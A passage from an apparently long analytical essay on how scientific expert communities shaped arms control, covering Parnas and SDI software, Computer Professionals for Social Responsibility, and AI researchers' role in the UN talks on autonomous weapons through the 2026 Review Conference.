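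*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) uses this history to dispute the common view that an AI arms race is inevitable, arguing that organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. The article also concludes from the history of nuclear weapons that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that complex military systems will have accidents that human supervision cannot reliably prevent.

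A sceptic would say that governments use experts when they want an agreement and ignore them when they don't. The Joint Verification Experiment fits this view well, and so does the Group of Scientific Experts, at least on timing. Its members worked for almost two decades before serious negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the main testing states except China had stopped testing. The delay suggests that technical readiness was not enough to bring about a treaty.

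The NRDC stations fit less well, because American scientists went ahead while their own government opposed the test ban they wanted. But Gorbachev wanted the ban too, and the seismologists would not have gone to the Soviet Union if he hadn't. The support of one government seems to have been enough to run the experiment but not to get a treaty.

The sceptic has more trouble explaining what the agreements contain. The monitoring network in the 1996 treaty closely follows what the Geneva group had designed and tested, and diplomats could not have invented it in the two and a half years they had. The ABM Treaty is harder to judge. Kosygin's anger in 1967 shows that Soviet leaders did not start out with the American idea, which supports Adler. But by 1972 they also had their own reasons to sign. The United States was building a missile defence with better technology, and the Soviet system around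 Moscow was expensive and not very good. Nobody can rerun the negotiations without Pugwash, so it is hard to say how much its influence counted compared with these other reasons.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Adler's: governments decided when to negotiate, and experts had a large influence on which agreements were available once they did. Adler also chose a field in which treaties had been signed, so the article offers little evidence about expert communities that formed but achieved nothing. This matters for Maas's use of the article, because AI experts who organise can have a verification system ready, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think that they can make reluctant governments want one. Kennedy also appointed members of the expert community Adler studied to office, whereas the computer scientists of the 1980s mostly had to persuade the government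 from outside.

### Parnas on missile defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", explored a system of satellites, sensors and interceptors that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Deploying it would have broken the ABM Treaty. The system would also have needed software to detect an attack, track thousands of objects, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, all within minutes.

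The programme's office set up a panel on this "battle management" software in 1985. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned that June and attached eight short essays to his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) said his objections were not political. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not oppose weapons research in general.

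Parnas began by asking why software fails more often than bridges. Engineers describe most physical structures with continuous functions, in which a small change in input causes only a small change in output, so they can test a bridge at a few loads and trust the values in between. A program has discrete states, and changing one digit can make it behave quite differently. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they repeat the same small circuits many times, so engineers can test one and trust the copies. Software has little such repetition. Large programs become reliable as people use them and fix the errors they find.

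Nobody could test SDI's software in a realistic nuclear attack, and a real attack would be over before programmers could correct any errors. The designers would also have to write the software without knowing what Soviet decoys looked like, how many targets would come, or which of their own satellites would still be working. Parnas accepted that some systems keep running when parts fail, but only where engineers can predict the likely failures, where the failures are rare and independent of one another, and where the system has spare capacity and no strict deadlines. SDI met none of these conditions. Parnas argued that even if a working program was logically possible, nobody could ever have good reason to trust it, and a president who gave up nuclear deterrence for a shield would need that trust.

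Three of the essays dealt with tools that supporters hoped would help. Parnas considered much of the AI of the day dangerous for this purpose. Its programmers collected rules of thumb from human experts and added a rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle, so its behaviour was "poorly understood and hard to predict." There were also no human experts to copy, since nobody could reliably pick out warheads among decoys in space. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not help, because nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI, which had to describe a battle that the enemy would design. Formal verification had the same problem and could then handle only small programs. Parnas had seen no proof of a program anywhere near 500 lines long.

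The objection about length is much weaker now. In 2009 an Australian team proved that an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines was correct, and proof tools have improved greatly since. The objection about specifications remains much stronger, and it applies to any AI system whose makers cannot say exactly what it should do in unforeseen situations.

Some computer scientists disagreed with Parnas at once. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a July 1985 note, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had not appealed to such a law. By December McCarthy was drafting a joint reply, *Statement on SDI* (1985), to colleagues who said that nobody could make the software reliable enough. Notes in the same file include a concession that the space programme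 had suffered system failures. The comparison with spaceflight is limited, because NASA could rehearse its missions and no opponent was trying to make them fail.

### The Eastport panel and the congressional assessment

The rest of the panel continued as the Eastport Study Group. Its contributors included Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, professors from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley, a retired air force general and two officials of the Office of Naval Research. They met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", provided that the programme changed the design of the whole system.

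The group agreed with Parnas more than the headlines suggested. It called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence, accepted that nobody could test the full system except in a war, and thought that software was reaching firm limits of complexity and reliability. It harshly criticised the contractors for designing satellites and weapons first and treating the software as an extra costing less than five percent of the total.

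The Eastport Study Group proposed making the software easier by giving up tight coordination. The contractors had planned a tightly coordinated system with a shared record of every object in the sky. The group found that such coordination, for example to stop two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases. Without it, small groups of satellites could fight more or less separately, and engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested in an all-out attack. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners expect about the same rate in war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

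This is a reasonable answer to the problem of size, but it depends on the failures being independent. Suppose ten groups of satellites each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If all ten run the same program and a new type of decoy triggers the same error in each, that chance is still one in ten. Mechanical faults in missiles are mostly independent, but copied software has the same errors in every copy, and a clever attacker would look for those errors. Different teams could write a different program for each group, at a much higher cost, but they would still be guessing at the same unknown decoys.

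The two sides also had different goals. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be close to perfect, and asked whether a later system could leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Software that sometimes fails could create that doubt but could not make nuclear weapons obsolete, so Parnas had the stronger argument about what Reagan had promised the public.

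At Congress's request, its scientific advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment spent almost two years on *SDI* (1988), which came out in May 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported its finding that the system would "likely" suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which rejected the finding, reported it more carefully as a "significant probability" of such a failure. The assessors used that phrase and explained that they meant a probability large enough to take seriously. This is weaker than "likely", but still a serious problem for a system that would have to work the first time.

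Nobody built the SDI system, so neither Parnas's prediction nor Eastport's was tested. Smaller missile defences have been used in wars, and their record suggests that the worry about software was justified. Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* describes how software errors in the Patriot system contributed to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, even though Patriot was far simpler than SDI and engineers had been able to test it.

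### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Parnas had allies in an organisation older than SDI. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started a mailing list about computers and nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an American air defence network early in his career. People from Stanford and nearby companies joined, and in 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) gives a history of CPSR based on its archives and interviews with seven leading members. CPSR copied the local chapters and professional tone of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group against nuclear war.

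Members read military planning documents and explained to the public, the press and other computer scientists where the computers were likely to fail. They argued among themselves about whether to say that a weapon was wrong or only that it would not work. In public they mostly chose the technical argument, which drew on their expertise and was harder to dismiss as politics. But it had a weakness as a basis for arms control, because someone who opposes a weapon only because its software is unreliable has no objection left once the software improves.

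CPSR's members also depended on the institutions they criticised. Military money dominated American computer science at the time, and Finn and DuPont report that some members lost opportunities because of their activism. A major computing conference refused the group a booth. Activists in a neighbouring group who worked for defence contractors risked their security clearances. Xerox's managers did not support CPSR but left it alone, which probably helps explain why it began there.

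After 1989 the nuclear threat seemed to fade, and CPSR ran short of money and changed leaders. Privacy and surveillance became its main subjects, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group defending civil liberties online, helped fund its work. Some members went on to found influential privacy organisations. CPSR lasted until May 2013. In the Public Sphere Project's notice of the closure, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, a former colleague blamed a general decline of membership organisations and added that the questions about AI in warfare remained.

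According to the same notice, Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director and a former army medic, worked for many years with Pugwash members and other disarmament scientists in Italy. The two communities therefore had some contact, but it seems to have depended largely on Chapman's interests, and CPSR had turned to other subjects well before he died in 2010.

### What physicists had and computer scientists lacked

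President Dwight Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in the White House in 1957, and physicists dominated it until Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. From 1960 JASON, a group that was also mostly physicists at first, spent its summers working on classified problems for the Pentagon. Many of these people had held security clearances since the wartime bomb project. They could read secret data, advise a president in private and sometimes criticise the policy in public afterwards.

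Computer science was at first too young to have much influence on missile defence policy. *Arguments that Count* (Slayton, 2013), a history of physicists and computer scientists in missile defence, shows that science advisers in the 1950s knew such a defence would need very fast computers. They had no way to analyse the risks of those computers, so they analysed radars and missiles instead. When computer professionals objected to a missile defence plan in the late 1960s, officials could dismiss their objections as pessimism. According to Kanakia, computer professionals' standing had risen enough by the 1980s for the Pentagon to put them on expert panels. Parnas's resignation made the front page of the *New York Times* partly because he had been a member of one of these panels.

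The Pentagon funded much of both seismology and computer science, but for largely different purposes. Vela Uniform paid seismologists to study whether anyone could verify compliance with a treaty, and it kept paying them even when no treaty was in sight. The military's computing money went mostly to people who built things. A computer scientist who wanted to spend ten years studying whether missile defence software could be trusted had no comparable programme to apply to. Parnas complained that the SDI panel had no member who had built real battle management software, and that all its members "stand to profit from continuation of the program."

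Physicists had conflicts of interest too, and some of the most enthusiastic supporters of SDI worked in the weapons laboratories. Cimbala (2014), discussing Slayton's history in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, notes that both professions were internally divided over missile defence. University physicists could afford to turn down SDI money, however. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, counted nearly 7,000 scientists who had pledged to refuse it, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of the country's top 20 physics departments. The pledge, which computer scientists also signed, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous", according to the text on the American Physical Society's website.

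The largest difference was probably that physicists had something to measure. In 1987 a panel of physicists with access to secret data reported that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. An SDI supporter could hope for the improvement but could not easily dispute the gap, whereas Parnas had no comparable figure to cite. Slayton found in an earlier article, *Speaking as scientists*, that physicists reached a measure of agreement by appealing to natural laws, while computing professionals remained split between theory and practice. *Disciplining Technopolitics*, another of Slayton's studies, adds that computer experts persuaded people by appealing to common sense, since everyone has seen a computer crash. This argument worked well in newspapers, but negotiators could not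 write it into a treaty.

The treaties of the time also gave computer scientists little to do. The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, launchers and large radars, which satellites could see, and no inspector had to examine a program. Seismologists had recurring work because each test-ban proposal raised the question of what their instruments could detect. Computer scientists mainly judged whether their own country's weapon would work, which could help a parliament decide on a budget but not help one state check another's compliance.

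Like the physicists, AI researchers today hold official posts, in their case at government AI institutes. Bucknall and colleagues mention a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes. AI researchers also have far more contact with the rival country than physicists had in 1957. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for Americans. The two governments cooperate much less. But few AI researchers appear to have security clearances, and some of those CSET surveyed in 2020 considered clearances a drawback of defence work.

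AI researchers have more money than the seismologists did, but much of it comes from companies that sell AI systems. Parnas's complaint about the SDI panel would apply to many of the people best qualified to judge a frontier model. Following the example of Vela Uniform, a government could get around this problem by funding research on verifying treaties over many years, whether or not it currently wants a treaty.

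AI researchers face measurement problems that fall between those of the physicists and the computer scientists. An inspector could count or estimate chips, electricity use and computing power, much as a seismologist estimates the yield of a nuclear test, so a limit on computing power would give AI researchers a job like the seismologists'. Predicting how a model will behave in an untested situation is closer to Parnas's problem. A rule that a model must be safe would therefore leave AI researchers arguing, as Parnas and the Eastport panel did, about how far to trust software that nobody can fully test.

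## AI researchers in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and AI researchers have advised, lobbied and criticised them from the start. This is the longest-running contact between AI researchers and arms control experts. The subject is closer to Parnas's problem than to the seismologists', because the same drone can be autonomous or piloted depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which from the outside.

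### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined. States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules about particular weapons are mostly in five protocols, each on one category, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A state can join some protocols and not others. The convention has no inspectors.

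Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, whether on procedure or on a treaty. Observers, including the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, may speak by long-standing practice but cannot block decisions. Before the Review Conference of November 2026, which was to settle the future of the talks, diplomats expected Russia to challenge that practice, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia did so, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute took up most of the first day.

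An AI researcher can attend the talks as a member of a government's delegation, as a presenter invited by the chair, or as an observer with a campaign group. Anyone with a sponsor can also speak at the lunchtime events held alongside the official sessions. Only members of a national delegation have any say over the text.

### From the first meeting to the 2026 Review Conference

The first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, was informal and lasted four days. Two more followed in 2015 and 2016, and states then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are mostly diplomats and lawyers. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues, and the group met that November instead. In 2019 states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons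 and that humans remain responsible for using them. A Review Conference in 2021 did little more than continue the talks.

In 2023 states gave the group the more definite task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. From 2024 the Dutch chair presented and revised a "rolling text" of these elements. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

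The group's last session under that mandate, in early September 2026, went badly for them. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia asked for late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that the laws of war already cover the subject, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. The group agreed on a text only after about 15 hours of cuts in a closed session with the cameras off. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, the two delegations removed passages that would have required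 weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to take ethics into account, and humans to verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed to negotiate a binding protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower version that would finish in 2028.

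The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome. Supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about 2:00 a.m. it was just an instrument that states would "negotiate". Russia reportedly rejected "negotiate" too, along with any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

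States agreed to have the expert group draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views are fair, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument rather than elements of one, but the United States and Russia kept their veto over what it will contain.

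### The International Committee for Robot Arms Control

AI researchers had organised before the diplomats did. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Altmann had spent years on sensors for checking compliance with arms treaties, so the committee was a small collaboration between arms control experts and AI researchers from the start. It later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has lobbied for a ban since 2013.

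Altmann and Mark Gubrud, another physicist on the committee, also produced one of the few technical proposals for checking a ban. In a 2013 working paper they suggested that states record what the operator saw and did each time a remotely controlled weapon attacked. The state would keep the recording secret but deposit a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the file, with a treaty organisation. Changing any part of the recording would change the hash. If another state later claimed that a machine had chosen the target, inspectors could ask for that one recording and recompute its hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

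The scheme would make it hard for a state to fabricate evidence of a human decision after an accusation. It would not reveal attacks that the state never recorded, and the state could stage a recording at the time of an attack. Still, a year before the talks began, the scheme addressed how a rival could check compliance with a rule, which is the first question an arms control expert would ask. Diplomats have not agreed on a rule to check, so it is unsurprising that they have not taken up the scheme.

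### Testimony and open letters

The chair of the 2014 meeting invited Sharkey and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, to argue opposite sides. Arkin, whose research had included Pentagon-funded work on making robots obey the laws of war, thought machines might eventually follow those laws better than frightened or angry soldiers do. He favoured a moratorium, not a ban, until that was established. Sharkey answered that no machine could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or judge whether an attack was proportionate. The diplomats therefore heard experts in the field disagree, as Congress had over missile defence software.

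Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a different case for a ban at the 2015 meeting. He expected such weapons to work well. In a comment for *Nature* soon afterwards, he wrote that range, speed and payload would limit them more than any weakness in their AI. Better software would therefore strengthen his objection, but not the one Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had made to missile defence.

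Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, along with celebrities such as Stephen Hawking, signed the first large open letter on autonomous weapons, released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. They warned that these weapons would be cheap, need no rare materials and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". For a second letter, in August 2017, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh gathered signatures from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies. They asked the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and offered their engineers' technical advice, but didn't specify what a treaty should prohibit.

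The letters showed that many AI researchers objected, and later surveys of the profession found the same. They were less useful to negotiators, who need to know which weapons a rule would cover and what would count as a breach.

### The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons was set up to inform the UN talks and began work in 2017. The German foreign ministry paid for it and a Berlin think tank ran it. Its members came from computer science, robotics, law, philosophy, the armed forces and security studies. They wrote short reports, timed for the sessions in Geneva, on what current computing methods can do, how people and machines share decisions, and how states might verify compliance with a rule.

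Its most useful idea was to divide human control into two parts. Control by design means engineers build the weapon so that an operator can understand the situation and intervene. Control in use means commanders give the operator enough time, information and authority to do so. A weapon can have control by design but lack control in use if an officer has to approve a target every few seconds. Neither a machine learning engineer nor a treaty lawyer would probably reach this distinction alone, since the engineer knows what the interface can show and the lawyer knows who is responsible for the order.

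### How many technical experts took part, and what they changed

Nobody seems to have counted the technical experts at the UN talks, although someone could make a rough count from the UN's published lists of participants. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) state that technical experts "remain underrepresented" in the talks and similar forums, but they give no figures. Most of the paper's writers are AI researchers who want a larger role for their field, so they have an interest in making this claim.

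It is probably right about the drafting, however, even though prominent researchers spoke in the early years. The *Washington Post*'s sources described American and Russian teams of about ten lawyers each in September 2026, nearly twice the size of other delegations. A Human Rights Watch official described the American team as diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers, and some of the Pentagon representatives may have had technical training. But a country with five delegates can hardly spare one to work out what "reliable" should mean for a neural network, and the smaller delegations reportedly could not keep up when the text changed quickly.

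Researchers had their clearest successes outside the Geneva talks. In 2018 Walsh and more than 50 colleagues threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. Within days the university's president promised it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In Belgium, AI researchers wrote to their government in 2017, and parliament called for a ban in 2018. In 2026 Belgium was one of the seven states behind the treaty proposal. Campaign groups had also lobbied there, so the researchers were not solely responsible.

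In Geneva, AI researchers helped keep autonomous weapons on the agenda and gave the campaign scientific authority. They were only partly responsible for the agenda, because Human Rights Watch and a UN human rights investigator had called for action before states agreed to the first meeting. It is much harder to trace the wording of any agreed text to the researchers, in the way that the monitoring network in the 1996 test-ban treaty can be traced to seismologists.

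### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, during the expert group's first meeting, Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed a short film called "Slaughterbots" at a side event. In the film, a company unveils a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a few grams of explosive. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the necessary technology already exists and that there is still time to stop such weapons.

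Paul Scharre replied that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons and then moved to a Washington think tank. He accepted that somebody could build a small drone of this kind. But the film's scenario also depended on governments mass-producing the drones as weapons of mass destruction, defences failing, and terrorists getting hold of military stocks and coordinating a huge attack. Scharre found these assumptions questionable at best and thought that frightening people with them made serious discussion harder. He argued that armies already had ways to stop small drones, that even simple netting would help, and that a treaty would do little against terrorists because they don't sign treaties.

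Russell replied in January 2018 with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that weapons needing no human operator differ from other small arms because one person can launch a million of them. Defences would have to protect every possible target because an attacker could choose the weakest. They agreed that terrorists would ignore a treaty, but said that terrorists depend on factories for such weapons. They expected far fewer to reach the black market if no government ordered them in bulk. They compared this to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which have kept industry from mass-producing them.

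The two sides agreed on most of the engineering. Scharre reasoned from what governments usually want and do, while Russell and colleagues reasoned from what the technology would allow, and each side said little about the other's subject. The film gives no reason why a government would order millions of assassination drones, and Scharre relied on defences that had never been used against a large swarm.

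The war in Ukraine has since tested some of these claims. Both armies make small attack drones in enormous numbers, which counts against Scharre's doubts about mass production, although they use them mainly on the battlefield and mostly with human pilots. Both also hang nets over roads and jam radio links, as Scharre would have expected, but the drones still kill many people. Jamming has given both armies a reason to let drones finish their attacks without a pilot. The film's central prediction remains untested because nobody is known to have used a face-recognising swarm against a city.

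### The 2019 roadmap

Less than two years after this exchange, Scharre and Russell published a plan with Arkin, Walsh and three other AI and robotics researchers, Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh and Bart Selman. Some of the seven wanted a ban and others opposed one, so they looked for measures they could all accept.

They first proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on autonomous weapons that kill people. It would not have covered weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, or weapons that pursue, within a limited time and area, a particular person whom a human has chosen. No state adopted it. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is still in use. The Red Cross has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people since 2021, and Stop Killer Robots complained after the 2026 conference about the delay to such a ban. Both had their own humanitarian reasons, and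 there is no sign that they took the idea from the roadmap.

The second proposal was for states to define principles for human involvement in the use of force. States endorsed eleven guiding principles within weeks, but diplomats had agreed on most of them in 2018, before the roadmap existed. None of the principles specifies how much human involvement is enough.

To prevent accidental wars, the seven suggested familiar kinds of confidence-building measures. They proposed that autonomous systems should never fire first without human authorisation, that armies should be able to recall them, and that rivals should not jam the recall signal. The closest official equivalent is an American-led political declaration of 2023, which more than 50 states endorsed. It commits them to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but contains no promise about jamming. The declaration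 is voluntary, and Russia and China have not joined.

The fourth proposal was to keep the technology away from criminals and terrorists, for example by making civilian drones harder to convert into weapons and having manufacturers check their customers. Under the guiding principles, states should consider this risk, but the principles don't specify how. Finally, the seven asked for research on reducing harm to civilians. Armed forces fund some of this research, but they would have done so without the proposal.

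The roadmap shows that an AI researcher who wants a ban and a security expert who doubts one can agree on specific rules. It had almost no influence on governments, perhaps partly because the seven had no official role and no government to sponsor their text. They wrote it in their spare time and then returned to their jobs, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades on government salaries.

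### Defining an autonomous weapon

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It spread quickly because it moved the debate from what counts as a robot to what people must do. It also let states agree without deciding very much, because it doesn't specify how much control is enough. An officer with five minutes and a video feed to approve a strike has some control, and so does one with ten seconds and a number on a screen. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Simmons-Edler and colleagues find no easier to measure.

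Definitions of the weapons themselves cause as much trouble. The American definition covers any system that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Critics object that this includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition, which matches one China put forward in 2018, covers only systems that learn to do more than humans expected, with no human involved. It excludes practically every weapon now in use, so a state can support a ban on such systems without giving anything up.

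Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose team included Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, propose to look at behaviour instead. A system needs extra oversight if it meets two criteria. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates the typical risks, such as mistaking targets in unfamiliar terrain or getting worse after deployment. And the machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice to a human who decides. The definitions sort some familiar systems quite differently:

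| System | American definition | Learns beyond human expectations | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Covered, according to critics | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that homes in on radars | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lancet, a Russian attack drone with reported AI targeting | Covered when it picks its own target | Not covered | Covered |
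| Language model that recommends targets to a commander | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row best supports the proposal, because people often defer to a machine's advice under time pressure. A rule that applies only when no human is involved would therefore overlook much of the risk. The Harpy is the best argument against using the proposal on its own. It attacks without human approval, and its simple software would not reassure a humanitarian lawyer. Rivals would also find it hard to verify the first criterion, since an inspector would need access to the software to find out whether a weapon depends on a neural network.

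Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a voluntary group of states to agree on tests, such as how well a targeting system must perform in terrain it was not trained on. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff. This is verification in the engineering sense. It could prevent accidents, which every army wants to avoid, without requiring states to reveal secrets. It would not give rivals evidence that a state had kept its promises, and they don't try to solve that problem. They also ask for binding bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and AI that gives orders to soldiers.

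### Whether precision would have helped

Simmons-Edler and colleagues blame the slow talks on vague definitions, abstract debate and, above all, the absence of AI experts. The events of 2026 suggest that this is at most a small part of the explanation. AI researchers could have made the words "predictable" and "reliable" precise. They might have proposed that a system identify vehicles correctly at some minimum rate in each type of terrain where it will be used, and that engineers repeat the test after every software update. But the United States and Russia deleted the words rather than ask for a better definition.

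They also deleted the requirement that a human verify targets before a strike, which was already one of the clearest provisions in the draft. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said in November that his delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, so no definition could have secured Russia's agreement.

The American argument that existing law is enough deserves consideration. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever the weapon, and a government may reasonably fear that a foreign court will interpret a new term such as "reliable" differently from its own lawyers. More precise wording could ease that fear, but it wouldn't address a government's wish to avoid restrictions. It might even increase resistance, because a government can sign a vague rule and interpret it generously later, whereas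 its defence ministry can see exactly which weapons it would lose under a precise one.

The protocol on blinding lasers suggests that precise drafting helps when governments have little stake in the weapon being banned. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely. The definition was narrow enough to exclude the rangefinders and target markers that armies relied on, and the Pentagon had just decided that it could do without blinding weapons. The careful drafting reassured governments that they would lose nothing they valued. AI researchers could have offered similar reassurance in about 2015, when few armies had invested much in machine learning. The roadmap's moratorium, with its list of exceptions, came close, but by the time it appeared the United States, Russia and China were all paying for autonomous weapons, and banning any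 category worth banning would have required at least one government to give up a programme.

Under the consensus rule, two determined opponents could block a treaty despite majority support, so the number of supporters does not show how close a treaty is. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument at the 2026 conference, though Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is weaker. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

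### The pace of the talks and the pace of AI

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). When the talks began in 2014, the best AI systems could label the objects in a photograph. In 2019, when states endorsed the guiding principles, the leading language models had trouble staying on one subject for a page. In 2026, American forces used a chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NV, citing the *Washington Post*. By then, diplomats had spent more than twelve years on the question and still had no rule to apply to it.

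Part of the delay comes from how little the expert group meets, about ten days in a typical year. Peru's draft mandate would have provided 15 days a year, and even the seven states' more ambitious plan needed only 25 days in total. If the group finishes a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and every state accepts it, enough governments must still ratify it before it takes effect. Ratification took nearly three years for the protocol on blinding lasers and three for the next one, on unexploded munitions. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore probably take effect in about 2031, 17 years after the first meeting.

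A slow negotiation need not produce an outdated rule, since a duty to have a human verify each target would mean much the same for a drone of 2014 as for one of 2026. Test standards become outdated sooner, as do definitions that depend on the technology, which is why Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a permanent forum that can revise them. Delay does greater harm politically, because most governments in 2014 could have given up weapons they didn't have, but many now own such weapons or have seen them work in Ukraine. ABC News reports that activists believe armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few cases, though not yet on a large scale.

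States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the convention, without the opponents. They did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and each negotiation took less than a year and a half. Løvold argues that this is now the only way forward. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be ready before 2028, and AI researchers would probably find it easier to get a hearing in the talks, but it would not at first bind the countries that build the most advanced military AI.

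## A cryptographic method for inspecting nuclear warheads

In June 2014, two physicists and a computer scientist proposed in *Nature* a new way for an inspector to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. The physicists, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, were both at Princeton University. Glaser studied arms control, and Goldston had directed a fusion energy laboratory. The computer scientist, Boaz Barak, was a cryptography expert then at Microsoft Research.

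### Why inspectors do not look inside warheads

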